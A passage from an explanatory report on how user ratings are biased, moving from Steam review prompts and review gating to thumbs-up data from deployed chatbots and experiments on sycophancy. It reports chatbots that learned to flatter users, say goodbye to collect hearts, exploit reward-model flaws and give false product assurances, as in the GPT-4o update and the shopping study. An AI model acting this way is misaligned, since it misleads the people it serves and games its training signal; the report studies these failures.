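| Correlation with early reviews, all reviews | 0.40 → 0.30 | 0.36 → 0.22 |
| Correlation with early reviews, 20 per month | 0.28 → 0.18 | 0.27 → 0.08 |

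Pass-through fell much further just above the threshold than just below it, partly because of arithmetic. If a game has four positive reviews for every negative one, doubling the negative reviews lowers its score from 80% to 67%. If it has 19 positive reviews for every negative one, the same doubling lowers its score from 95% to 90%. Adding thousands of positive reviews therefore makes a score harder to move, even if players still react as strongly to a bad month.

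The positive share also fell less among the added reviews. In each game's worst months, it fell from 97.0% to 96.1% among those reviews, compared with a fall from 88.1% to 81.4% among players with two to three hours. After allowing for the arithmetic, the response among the added reviews was about half as strong, although the uncertainty interval runs from 22% to 100%. Chen and colleagues estimate that the arithmetic and the weaker response contributed about equally to the drop in pass-through.

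### Sensitivity and criterion

A smoke alarm can go off less often because its sensor has become worse at distinguishing smoke from steam, or because someone has set it to go off only in thicker smoke. In signal detection theory, the first change is a loss of sensitivity and the second is a stricter criterion. A rating system with a stricter criterion misses more real problems but gives fewer false alarms.

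Steam gives games labels such as "Mixed" or "Very Positive", which change when the score crosses fixed percentage cut-offs. Chen and colleagues applied the same cut-offs to the reviews on each side of the threshold. They called a month bad if the early score was at least ten points below its recent median, and calm if it was within five points. Just above the threshold, the label dropped in 42% of bad months before the launch but in only 12% afterwards. It also dropped less often in calm months.

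The standard measures of sensitivity, *d′*, and criterion, *c*, combine the share of bad months detected, *H*, with the share of calm months that cause a false alarm, *F*:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

The function *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. The criterion rose from 0.64 to 1.25 just above the threshold and from 0.50 to 0.74 just below it. The label's sensitivity also appeared to fall, but 72 bad months before the launch and 32 after it are too few to establish this.

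The reviews behind the label tell a somewhat different story. If the researchers drew just 20 reviews per month from each group, the correlation with early reviews fell more above the threshold than below it. With all the reviews, the two groups lost similar amounts. A typical month had 47 reviews in the three-to-four-hour group before the launch and 176 after it, and having about four times as many reviews roughly halves the random error. Chen and colleagues express this trade-off as

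$$\frac{D'}{D} = \phi\,\sqrt{\frac{n'R'(1-R')}{nR(1-R)}}$$

*D* is the ratio of signal to random noise, *n* is the number of reviews and *R* is the positive share. A prime marks values after the launch. The factor φ is the fraction of the original response that remains after the less responsive reviews are added, and they estimate it at 0.70 relative to the group below the threshold. The formula gives 0.52 if the number of reviews stays the same and 1.08 with the actual increase. Each review therefore became less informative, but the extra reviews could make up for it.

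The observed ratios were 0.47 and 0.83. The second is below the predicted value because more reviews reduce only random error. Its uncertainty interval runs from 0.55 to 1.21, so the extra reviews may have offset all or only part of the loss.

A buyer who looks only at the label doesn't benefit much from the extra precision. In a reconstruction of Steam's public 30-day score, the label dropped in 38% of bad months before the launch and 9% afterwards. False alarms fell from 10% of calm months to 3%. No other rule the researchers tried clearly caught more bad months while keeping false alarms at 3%. A more sensitive rule could catch 39% of bad months, but it would also give false alarms in 20% of calm months. These comparisons cover the whole store score, so they also reflect other changes between the two periods, including the pandemic.

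### Why complaints still showed

The prompt added more praise than complaints. Just above the threshold, added reviews made up 81% of the praise and 57% of the complaints. If a game becomes duller and fewer people praise it unprompted, prompted praise can hide the change. But complaints from angry players still lower the score when the servers fail.

To check this, Chen and colleagues collected 143 failures, such as outages or lost progress, that developers had acknowledged in announcements. Compared with quiet periods, complaints per day rose by about 28% around failures before the launch and 26% around those after it. The overall score fell by 1.0 point around the earlier failures and 2.9 points around the later ones. The difference between these falls could be chance, especially as only 25 usable failures came after the launch, but there is no sign that the prompt hid the failures.

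Reviews from the first two hours of play did not become more negative after these failures in either period. New players may not notice lost progress or a broken late-game feature. Pass-through therefore measures how closely the score follows new players' opinions, and is an imperfect guide to whether the score reflects faults in the game.

The prompt had less effect on which games ranked higher. Across 1,066 games, with 50 reviews each, the correlation between players' ratings and critics' scores was 0.42 before the launch and 0.41 in the following 14 months or so. With 200 reviews per game, the researchers could not rule out a more meaningful decline, and agreement was lower by 2021 and 2022. Games may have changed by then while their critics' scores stayed fixed, so the later decline may be unrelated to the prompt.

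### Rating prompts after a success

A prompt set to appear after three hours will appear regardless of how the last session went. Apps can use a more selective trigger, such as asking for a rating after someone wins a game, finishes a workout or receives a delivery on time. A user who has just lost five games in a row does not get the prompt at that moment.

Apple's design guidance recommends asking for a rating after people have shown that they use an app, for example by completing a game level or an important task, and advises developers not to interrupt them. This is a sensible way to avoid annoying users, but waiting for a completed task also selects people for whom the app has just worked. The pleasure of finishing may then raise the rating further. Steam's prompt depends on hours played, so its 6.6-point effect does not estimate the effect of asking after a success.

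Apple and Google restrict how often apps can ask for reviews. Apple's standard prompt appears at most three times a year for each app, and users can turn such prompts off. Apple tells developers to use this prompt and disallows custom ones. Google also limits how often its standard prompt appears, and does not tell developers whether the prompt appeared or whether the user left a review. Developers therefore can't calculate what share of the people they tried to ask responded.

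### Screening out unhappy customers

Some businesses find out what customers think before deciding whether to ask for a public review, a practice marketers call review gating. An app might ask, "Are you enjoying this app?" and then send people who say yes to the rating page and people who say no to a private feedback form.

Suppose 700 of an app's 1,000 users are satisfied and 300 are not, and a tenth of each group would post a rating if asked. Asking everyone would produce 70 positive ratings and 30 negative ones. If the company first asks users privately whether they are satisfied, and then asks only those who say yes to post a rating, the app store receives the same 70 positive ratings and no negative ones. The share of positive ratings rises from 70% to 100%. The company knows from the private answers that 30% of its users are dissatisfied, but people deciding whether to install the app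 cannot see those answers.

A business can screen reviewers without asking them a question. A hotel receptionist who has just dealt with a complaint can leave that guest off the list for a review email. This is harder for a platform to detect because the selection happens before the platform receives anything.

Google tells Android developers not to ask users for their opinion before or while showing the rating prompt, such as whether they like the app or would give it five stars. It also forbids businesses on Google Maps from selectively asking for positive reviews. Neither rule stops a developer from asking when people are likely to be pleased. Google advises developers to wait until a user has used an app enough to give useful feedback, which would also exclude many people who disliked the app and stopped using it.

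The US Federal Trade Commission's *Endorsement Guides*, revised in 2023, give an example of screening in which a company asks recent buyers for private feedback and then invites only the very pleased ones to post online reviews. The Commission says this may be unfair or deceptive if it makes the posted reviews substantially more positive than they would otherwise have been. Inviting all recent buyers would be acceptable, even if the company said it hoped for good reviews.

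The guides explain how the Commission interprets the law and do not themselves carry penalties. A separate rule that took effect in October 2024 allows fines for practices such as buying fake reviews or paying for reviews on the condition that they are positive, but it does not specifically list screening customers before asking them for a review. The example in the guides involves customers who have already told the company what they think, so it does not settle whether an app may wait for a win before asking.

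## Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from deployed chatbots

Company logs record when chatbot users press the thumbs buttons, and several developers have reported what happened when they trained a chatbot on those clicks.

### Four biases in Meta's chat characters

Nie and colleagues give the most detailed account of how thumbs data can mislead. Meta opened its chat characters to the public in July 2024, and the team released eight more versions by March 2025. Four patterns in the clicks made the team's models for predicting thumbs-ups poor at identifying the better reply.

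Users often reward a concrete answer but not the clarifying question that led to it. Meta's training method can't credit the question for that later reward, because it holds the conversation so far fixed and improves only the next reply. Suppose an immediate answer gets a thumbs-up 6% of the time, while a clarifying question never gets one but leads to a better answer that gets one 10% of the time. Asking first pleases more users, but a model that scores one reply at a time gives the question a lower score than the immediate answer.

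The thumbs-ups that users give as they say goodbye can teach a model to favour farewells. Response selection may also skew these ratings, because people who stay to say good night have probably enjoyed the conversation, while those who did not may close the app without rating it.

The ratio of positive to negative labels varied widely between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation. People may enjoy one type more, or satisfied users may be more willing to click in one type. Either way, a model can use the type of conversation to predict the labels without judging the replies. Suppose that 90% of labels are positive in role-play and 60% in image generation, and that each supplies half the data. A model that always predicts 75% has an average loss of 0.56, using the formula for yes-or-no signals. If it learns only to recognise the type of conversation, and predicts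 90% or 60% accordingly, its loss falls to 0.50, but it still gives good and bad images the same score.

Finally, the models gave too much weight to how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the conversation and too little to the last reply. Someone who has just written "this is so much fun" may well give a thumbs-up to whatever comes next. The models can then score a careless reply in a happy conversation above a careful reply in a tense one.

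Some of this distortion cancels out when a developer compares several replies to the same message, because the type of conversation and the user's earlier mood are the same for all of them. But a reply might still score higher by sounding as if it belonged in a more cheerful or flirtatious conversation.

Nie and colleagues describe each of these patterns in a sentence or two and give no counts, so we don't know how common they are. Another team at Meta measured what a chatbot learns from such clicks.

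### Training on hearts

When Han and colleagues trained the Meta AI chatbot on hearts, the rate of hearts rose by up to 28%. Users often send a heart as a warm way to end a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The share of the chatbot's replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% with no weight on hearts to 2.0% with the lower weight and 2.8% with the higher weight. In one conversation, a user repeatedly typed gibberish and the chatbot said goodbye every time.

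Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions at the end of their replies, such as "How can I help you further?" This fits Han and colleagues' view that the chatbot had learned to end conversations, but it does not show that the chatbot stopped asking clarifying questions.

Goodbyes explain only a small part of the rise in hearts. If the extra farewells received hearts at twice the average rate, they would have raised the total by about 2%. Han and colleagues think the main change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

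It is less clear whether the replies improved. Average helpfulness scores from a separate reward model, trained on annotators' choices, fell by 4% with the lower weight and 16% with the higher weight. Safety scores also fell. The direction is clear, but the percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model trained on paired choices has no natural zero. The model that predicted hearts was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so a chatbot could raise its predicted heart score without becoming more accurate.

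### The failed twelfth version

Nie and colleagues had a more obvious failure with the twelfth version of their characters, released in November 2024. Before each release, a reward model compared the new and old versions' replies to the same prompts. The win rate is how often it preferred the new ones. The live tests measured the breadth of engagement, which is the average share of days on which users engaged with the characters, and its depth, which is how much users engaged if they did so at all.

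| Version | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the highest win rate on prompts from public users, but depth fell (confidence interval −5.6% to −0.2%). Depth is measured only among people who engaged, and this kind of selection can distort a randomised test. Selection probably does not explain the fall, because breadth hardly changed.

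The team's explanation is overfitting. A reward model is most reliable for replies like those it learned from. A chatbot trained too far towards high scores starts to write unusual replies that the reward model overrates. On prompts from internal testers, the reward model preferred version 11.

This is limited evidence against thumbs data, because the reward model behind the 70.7% learned from paired choices, which the team collected mainly from trained annotators. Nie and colleagues cite the failure as one reason for keeping user signals out of reinforcement learning, which suggests that version 12 may have used those signals. But they do not report how much weight each reward had, so readers cannot tell whether thumbs data contributed to the failure.

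After this failure they decided that win rates should stay below 65%, but their results offer little support for that limit. Versions 11 and 14 both exceeded it on user prompts, and engagement rose strongly each time. The gap between win rates on user and internal prompts may be a better warning sign, although one failed version cannot establish either rule.

The team now uses user signals only to help rank candidate replies in rejection sampling. The chatbot has already written the candidates, so the signals can only influence which of them it learns from. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot keeps adjusting towards whatever scores well and can drift into patterns such as constant goodbyes. Ranking limits how far one round of training can exploit the biases, but it does not remove them, because each new version still learns from the replies that the scores favoured.

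In a small comparison, the thumbs-up model gave win rates similar to those from the annotators' preference model, and its scores trended upward from version 7 to version 12, so its results gave no clear sign of the failure. Annotators' choices also have problems. When the team tested preference models on newer choices that annotators had made while chatting with the characters, the models predicted only about 50% to 55% correctly, close to guessing.

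### What users write without being asked

Users also give feedback in their own messages. In the logs of Google's coding assistant, Nam and colleagues found negative sentiment in about 7% of users' turns and positive sentiment in about 1%. Together these were far more common than clicks on the thumbs buttons. Developers often complain because they need to say what is wrong to get a better answer, while satisfied developers can just take the code and leave.

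Conversations with negative sentiment averaged about ten turns, compared with six for positive and four for neutral ones. Frustration may lengthen a conversation, but a long conversation also has more chances to contain a complaint. Either way, a company that asks for a rating only after the tenth message will reach a larger share of frustrated users than one that asks at random.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examines two public collections of chatbot conversations. LMSYS comes from a website where people compare models, and WildChat comes from people who used a free chatbot for everyday tasks in return for sharing their conversations. The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. More than half of these messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative.

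Their figure is much higher than the one for Google's assistant partly because they define feedback more broadly. They count rephrasing a request, pointing out a mistake and asking for missing information, even if the user sounds calm. When the tenant repeats her demand for a threatening letter, her message counts as negative feedback on the chatbot's advice, although the advice may be sound.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used an AI model to classify whether complaints from real conversations would apply to everyone who asked the same question. The model classified only 48% that way. Many of the others expressed personal preferences, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan. A developer who records that complaint as a thumbs-down trains the reward model to treat an ordinary pasta recipe as a bad answer.

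The content of a complaint can still be useful. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked AI models to improve replies that users had complained about, with or without seeing the complaint. A strong model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, while the rates for a small model were 53% and 26%. These rates are approximate because an AI grader judged whether each problem was fixed, and its judgments agreed only weakly with human checks on the real conversations.

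A second AI judge compared the revisions without seeing the complaint. When only the revision based on the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge chose that revision 34% of the time for the strong model and 54% for the small one. A developer who relies on such a judge could therefore wrongly conclude that user feedback is worthless.

### Refusals, corrections and disagreement

A chatbot that correctly refuses a request may disappoint the user. Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes gave valid refusals low scores because users rarely send hearts to them. Every reply without a heart counted as a negative example, even if the user did not dislike it. Filtering the training data with a small safety classifier helped only slightly, so the team relied on a separate safety reward to offset the bias.

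Liu and colleagues checked whether refusals explain why users complain. They compared how often refusals appeared among replies that drew negative feedback, replies that drew positive feedback and randomly chosen replies, using 1,000 conversation turns per group from each of LMSYS and WildChat. Refusals made up about 2.5% of replies in LMSYS and less than 1% in WildChat, with no meaningful difference between the groups. This implies that refusals caused few of the complaints and users complained about a refusal roughly as often as about any other reply.

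The comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect, because with about 25 refusals in each LMSYS group, chance alone could hide a 50% difference. The researchers also used an AI model to sort the feedback, and in a test it matched their own labels of positive, negative or no feedback only 55% of the time. Such errors tend to make the groups look more alike. Most of the conversations were with older models, which may have refused differently from current ones.

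The prompts that preceded positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average, and some users praised a model for not refusing improper requests. In LMSYS, some did this to encourage the model to go further. A developer who trains on praise could therefore reward the replies that a safety team wants to prevent.

Liu and colleagues also trained two small models to favour replies that drew positive feedback and avoid those that drew negative feedback. With the LMSYS data, one model's score on difficult tasks fell from 26.0 to 21.3, while its score on short questions stayed at 6.1 out of ten. The other model improved on the short questions, from 3.1 to 3.9, and hardly changed on the difficult tasks.

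None of these studies tested whether users rate a chatbot differently when it corrects or disagrees with them than when it agrees. Nam and colleagues point out that a correct reply may frustrate a user and a subtly wrong one may satisfy them. To tell a deserved thumbs-down from an undeserved one, researchers would have to check independently who was right, because click logs don't record this.

### Ratings of risky conversations with Claude

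The closest evidence on agreement comes from *Who's in Charge?*, which analysed 563,612 conversations that Claude users had rated between late 2024 and November 2025. About 80% of the ratings were thumbs-up. The researchers used Claude to identify conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. For example, the chatbot might confirm a conspiracy theory, call someone's partner toxic, or write an emotional message for the user to send word for word.

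Conversations in each of the three risk categories received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern held across topics, so differences in topic between risky and safe conversations don't alone explain it.

A much smaller group of conversations contained signs that the distortion had actually happened. Users who appeared to have made judgements or taken actions against their own values gave fewer thumbs-up than average, while those who appeared to have adopted false beliefs gave more. In Anthropic's summary, users tend to view risky conversations favourably in the moment but rate them poorly once they seem to have acted on them.

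That may be true, but these ratings are weak evidence for it, because regret helped define the group. The researchers identified distorted actions partly through statements such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". Someone who sent a message written by Claude and was pleased with the result would not have made such a statement. We would expect people who say they regret following the chatbot's advice to give it a thumbs-down.

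The high ratings from people with false beliefs have a similar problem. Signs that someone had adopted a belief included statements such as "you've opened my eyes" and "thank you for saving the day Claude". These are compliments, so selecting people who made them partly explains the group's high share of thumbs-up. The result is still consistent with an information effect, since people who have not discovered that a belief is false have no reason to rate the chatbot lower for it.

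Each rating also covers a whole conversation. A user may give a thumbs-up for a well-written letter in a conversation where the chatbot also encouraged a false suspicion, and the analysis cannot separate the two. It also compares different people in different conversations, so it does not show that anyone first liked the advice and later changed their mind. The next section describes experiments that test this more directly by comparing immediate and hindsight ratings of the same advice.

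The higher ratings of conversations that were merely risky are more convincing, because that group was not defined by regret or gratitude. But the risky replies may not have caused the higher ratings. People who ask a chatbot to make their romantic decisions may rate it generously whatever it tells them, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply.

The researchers also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit distorting replies from a chatbot, generated 32 replies to each, and checked which ones the model preferred. Selecting the replies it preferred barely changed the share that were distorting. The model therefore did not reliably discourage distorting replies, but it also did not show the apparent preference for them found in the thumbs data.

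People in distress may also be over-represented among those who rate. By November 2025, users in about 4% of rated conversations showed signs of moderate vulnerability, such as acute distress or a major disruption in their lives. In a random sample of all Claude conversations from one week that December, the figure was about 1.8%. The researchers warn against comparing the two samples directly, because people choose which conversations to rate. That selection could produce this gap if vulnerable users were more likely to click. The analysis did not compare thumbs-up rates by vulnerability, so it does not show whether distress raises or lowers ratings.

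### How better models change which conversations get rated

The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion rose during the year, especially after May 2025. Claude may have become more likely to mislead people, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal matters. Anthropic also suggests that Claude may have improved at routine tasks. If fewer people need to report broken code, personal conversations make up a larger share of the ratings even if they are no more common than before.

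Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 200 get a thumbs-down for broken code and 20 are risky personal conversations. The next model breaks code half as often, and nothing else changes. Users now submit 100 fewer complaints about code, so the total falls to 900 rated conversations. The 20 risky conversations rise from 2.0% to 2.2% of that total, and the share of thumbs-up rises too.

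If this explanation works only through a drop in complaints, it can account for only a limited increase. About a fifth of the rated conversations received a thumbs-down, so even if all of those disappeared and the number of other ratings stayed the same, the share of any remaining type would grow by at most a quarter. The increase could be larger if satisfied programmers also stopped rating, perhaps because working code no longer impresses them. Software development's share of rated conversations did fall over the period. But risky conversations also became more common within the personal topics where they were already most frequent, so a change in the mix of topics cannot explain the whole rise.

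The same problem affects comparisons between models released months apart. From April 2025 onward, the monthly share of thumbs-up was between 81% and 84%, higher than the average for the whole period. Claude may have improved, but users may also have changed what they rate. Weighting the ratings, which a later section covers, can correct for changes in topic if the company also records the topics of unrated conversations. To correct for changes in what users expect from a model, the company would need a measure of those expectations.

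### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known problem involving thumbs data began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

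OpenAI's update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In its early assessment, OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had "likely" amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

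Adding a reward based on thumbs data can favour flattery even if the main reward still penalises it. Suppose that a flattering reply scores one point lower than an honest one on the main reward and two points higher on predicted thumbs-ups. If thumbs data have 10% of the weight and the main reward has the rest, the flattering reply scores 0.7 points lower overall. If thumbs data have 40%, it scores 0.2 points higher, because the main reward's penalty is the same size but has less weight.

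OpenAI treated thumbs data as one contributing cause. It did not report results for a model trained with all the other changes but without the thumbs reward, the comparison that would show how much the clicks mattered. It also said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Nie and colleagues say that the thumbs-ups at the end of their characters' conversations reproduce the problem OpenAI found. In both cases, pleasant replies get thumbs-ups. But the model OpenAI described was too agreeable throughout a conversation, and OpenAI did not mention goodbyes, so the two problems may have different causes.

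User feedback also influenced the decision to release the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to A/B tests suggesting that users liked it. Those tests count thumbs-ups, and a model trained to earn them should do well, so good results were not an independent check on the training. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy at the time.

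### What developers have said since

In its May 2025 account of the failure, OpenAI still described thumbs data as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good.

Two months later, Han and colleagues still presented hearts as a practical way to train chatbots on what users like. Their main safeguard was to try different weights and stop before side effects became too severe. They also suggested a stricter approach for future work, rewarding a reply for predicted hearts only if it already scored well on helpfulness. This could reward a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in response to a greeting.

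In March 2026, Nie and colleagues went further, calling user signals unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning and describing how to use them well as an open question. The two Meta teams worked on different products and neither tested the other's method, so their results do not show which approach is better.

*Who's in Charge?* calls for research into training on users' long-term outcomes instead of their immediate satisfaction, and suggests that chatbots could occasionally check in with users. Nam and colleagues more modestly suggest using strong reactions to find conversations that researchers should read. The reactions do not need to be representative for this, because a person still decides whether the chatbot or the user was at fault.

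## Controlled experiments with people rating AI systems

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had the same shoppers rate a chatbot twice, before and after they learned whether the product it had helped them choose met their needs. The comparisons in the thumbs data from Claude were between different people.

### Foresight and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues call the benefit that a customer expects at the end of the conversation the foresight value. The hindsight value is the benefit to expect given the real state of the world, whatever the chatbot has led her to believe. In simplified notation:

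$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \sum_s b(s)\,U(s), \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \sum_s P(s)\,U(s)$$

Here *s* is a possible state of the world, such as a TV having 8K resolution or lacking it, and *U*(*s*) is the benefit to the customer in that state, given what she buys. The chatbot can influence the probabilities *b*, which are her beliefs after the conversation, but not the source of the probabilities *P*.

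Suppose a shopper needs an 8K TV. Buying one would be worth 1 to her, and buying a TV without 8K would be worth −1. One TV's listing doesn't give its resolution, and only 30% of such TVs have 8K, so the hindsight value of buying it is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If a shopping chatbot says it doesn't know, she buys nothing and gets 0. If it tells her that the TV has 8K and she becomes 95% sure, the foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, but the hindsight value is still −0.4. A developer who rewards foresight value therefore rewards the false assurance. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training makes highly rated replies more common.

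Liang and colleagues also work out how much of the future a rater needs to see. Suppose each step into the future counts for a fraction γ of the step before, and the benefit in any one step varies by at most *R*. If the rater sees *N* steps, the unseen remainder can change the comparison between two chatbots by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1} R}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.9 and *R* = 1, this limit is 9 if the rater sees no later steps, 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. A short wait may therefore add little, as with the garage repairs. The calculation assumes that the rater notices every consequence and gives each its proper weight.

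### Training with simulated customers

In the main task, a customer has one firm requirement and can buy one of three products or none. The chatbot has a listing of each product's price and eight features, with some details left unspecified. The customer has to ask the chatbot about the features and sometimes the prices.

Liang and colleagues scored the benefit to the customer as 0 if they bought nothing and −1 if they bought a product that lacked the required feature. If they bought a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, a customer who paid $1,860 when the cheapest suitable TV cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

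A large Llama model simulated the customers, who talked to chatbots from two stores, decided what to buy, and chose the store with the more satisfactory service. For immediate feedback, they chose the store before learning the outcome. For hindsight feedback, another simulation first revealed whether the product met the requirement. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 comparisons and used them to train smaller Llama models.

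When trained on immediate feedback, one of these models received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average benefit to customers was −0.71, worse than if they had bought nothing. With hindsight feedback, the average rating was 0.41 and the average benefit was 0.18. In one test conversation, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended a $1,010 TV as the cheapest with 8K, although the listing did not specify its resolution. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback recommended a $1,438 TV that did have 8K.

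Restaurant recommendations and course advice produced the same pattern. Training a Llama model on hindsight feedback about shopping alone also raised its average score on one set of tests for made-up information from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate feedback lowered it slightly to 0.43.

### The study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and randomly assigned half to each kind of chatbot. Each person received one of ten shopping scenarios, asked the chatbot about the required feature or the price, decided whether to buy, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

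| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer, −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, measured by returns | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings differed by 0.05 points. If the 100 ratings for each chatbot were independent, the margin of error for that difference is about 0.28, so a company could not have used it to choose between them. In ratings given after the outcome, the chatbot trained with hindsight scored 1.06 points higher. About 25 of these later ratings per chatbot would usually be enough to detect a difference that large.

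People's first ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback did not correlate significantly with how well their purchase turned out. First ratings of the other chatbot were correlated with the outcome, probably because accurate answers gave people a better idea of what they were buying.

The whole study took about five minutes, so the second rating came soon after the first. The drop from 3.74 to 2.65 is therefore an effect of new information and doesn't measure how opinions change over weeks. Everyone also rated in the same order, and being asked again right after bad news may have encouraged people to lower their scores. A comparison group that rated only once, after the outcome, would have made it possible to measure that effect.

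The task was simpler than most conversations with a chatbot. Participants picked from a few set questions and received replies that the researchers had generated in advance. The outcomes were also clear-cut, such as whether a TV had 8K resolution, while advice about a career or a quarrel may never prove clearly good or bad.

The training also relied on ratings from a Llama model instead of people. To check these ratings, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the model every time. This is encouraging, but ten scenarios are too few to rule out a true agreement rate as low as 69%, and a majority vote doesn't show how much individuals disagreed.

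In one failure, the chatbot trained with hindsight told a customer that only a $950 dishwasher had the adjustable racks she needed, although a $770 model had them too. She would learn that her dishwasher met the requirement, but not that she had overpaid. Hindsight feedback discourages only errors that the rater discovers. Liang and colleagues also tested a version that revealed the facts about all three products, which would expose this error, but real customers rarely get that much information.

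### Ratings after a personal conflict

People in the shopping study had no reason to prefer one answer over another except that it might be true, but someone asking about her own quarrel may also want to hear that she was right. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot over eight turns. One version of the chatbot affirmed the participant's actions about as often as leading commercial chatbots do, while the other disapproved of those actions. The table shows how the first version changed people's answers on seven-point scales.

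| Answer after the conversation | Effect of the affirming chatbot |
|---|---|
| Quality of the replies | +0.46 |
| Trust in the chatbot's ability | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −0.49 |

A developer who looked only at the first four rows would choose the affirming chatbot. Whether that would be a mistake depends partly on who was at fault in the dispute. In two further experiments, with 1,605 people in total, participants imagined themselves as someone whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong. Affirmation again raised the quality ratings, and it reduced participants' willingness to make amends by more than a point. The disputes in the live conversations had no such verdict, so some of those participants may not have been at fault.

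One of these further experiments also varied who had supposedly written the reply. People rated the same words 0.64 points higher in quality if they thought a person had written them, a larger difference than the effect of affirmation in the live conversations.

Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot, because people often took neutral replies as approval. Their results therefore cannot show whether affirmation raised the ratings or disapproval lowered them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues included one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). Among 391 people who discussed a personal situation, those with the affirming chatbot rated its emotional support about half a standard deviation higher than those with the neutral one. The two groups gave about the same ratings for practical advice.

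In another of their experiments, with 1,099 people, an affirming chatbot did not make people blame the other person more than a neutral one did. The disapproving chatbot may therefore have caused some of the gap in willingness to make amends by persuading people to apologise.

More affirmation can lower people's ratings of a chatbot. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people tasks such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. An ordinary chatbot already offered 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. When the researchers instructed it to be more sycophantic, people found it less useful and less enjoyable.

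These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues. Both teams tested a chatbot about as sycophantic as commercial ones, but Cheng and colleagues compared it with a more critical version, and Conlon and Schwardmann with a more flattering one. People may like roughly the amount of flattery they already get. They may also want comfort after a quarrel and accuracy when they invest.

In a three-week study of 1,364 people by Ibrahim and colleagues, those with a chatbot talked to it every other day and rated each session. People with an affirming chatbot kept rating their conversations as more helpful than people with a neutral one did, and felt increasingly understood. They also ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 out of seven compared with 5.70. This lower satisfaction would reduce the chatbot's ratings only if users noticed it and connected it to the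 chatbot.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a chatbot designed to seek a relationship with its users at first improved their mood more than one designed to avoid it, but the improvement shrank over repeated sessions. A company that surveys only new users would miss this decline.

### Anger and humanlike chatbots

Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022), in *Blame the Bot*, studied people who were angry before the conversation began. In one experiment, 197 people read a story in which a camera they had bought for a trip arrived broken. In the version meant to cause anger, the camera also arrived late and they had long waits on the phone. Participants then used one of two customer service chatbots, which followed the same script and ended by promising that a member of staff would get in touch. One was called "Automated Customer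 Service Center". The other was called "Jamie", had a face and wrote in the first person. A separate experiment used a sad story.

| Story | Plain chatbot, stars out of five | Humanlike chatbot, stars out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.16 | 3.44 |
| Angry | 2.58 | 2.09 |
| Sad | 1.90 | 2.53 |

Angry people preferred the plain chatbot and sad people the humanlike one, so knowing that customers are in a bad mood isn't enough to predict which chatbot they'll prefer. The gap after the neutral story could be due to chance. If we take the averages at face value, the humanlike chatbot would get the higher average rating if fewer than about 36% of the raters were angry and the rest were neutral. A company could therefore reverse the result by asking for ratings mainly after complaints.

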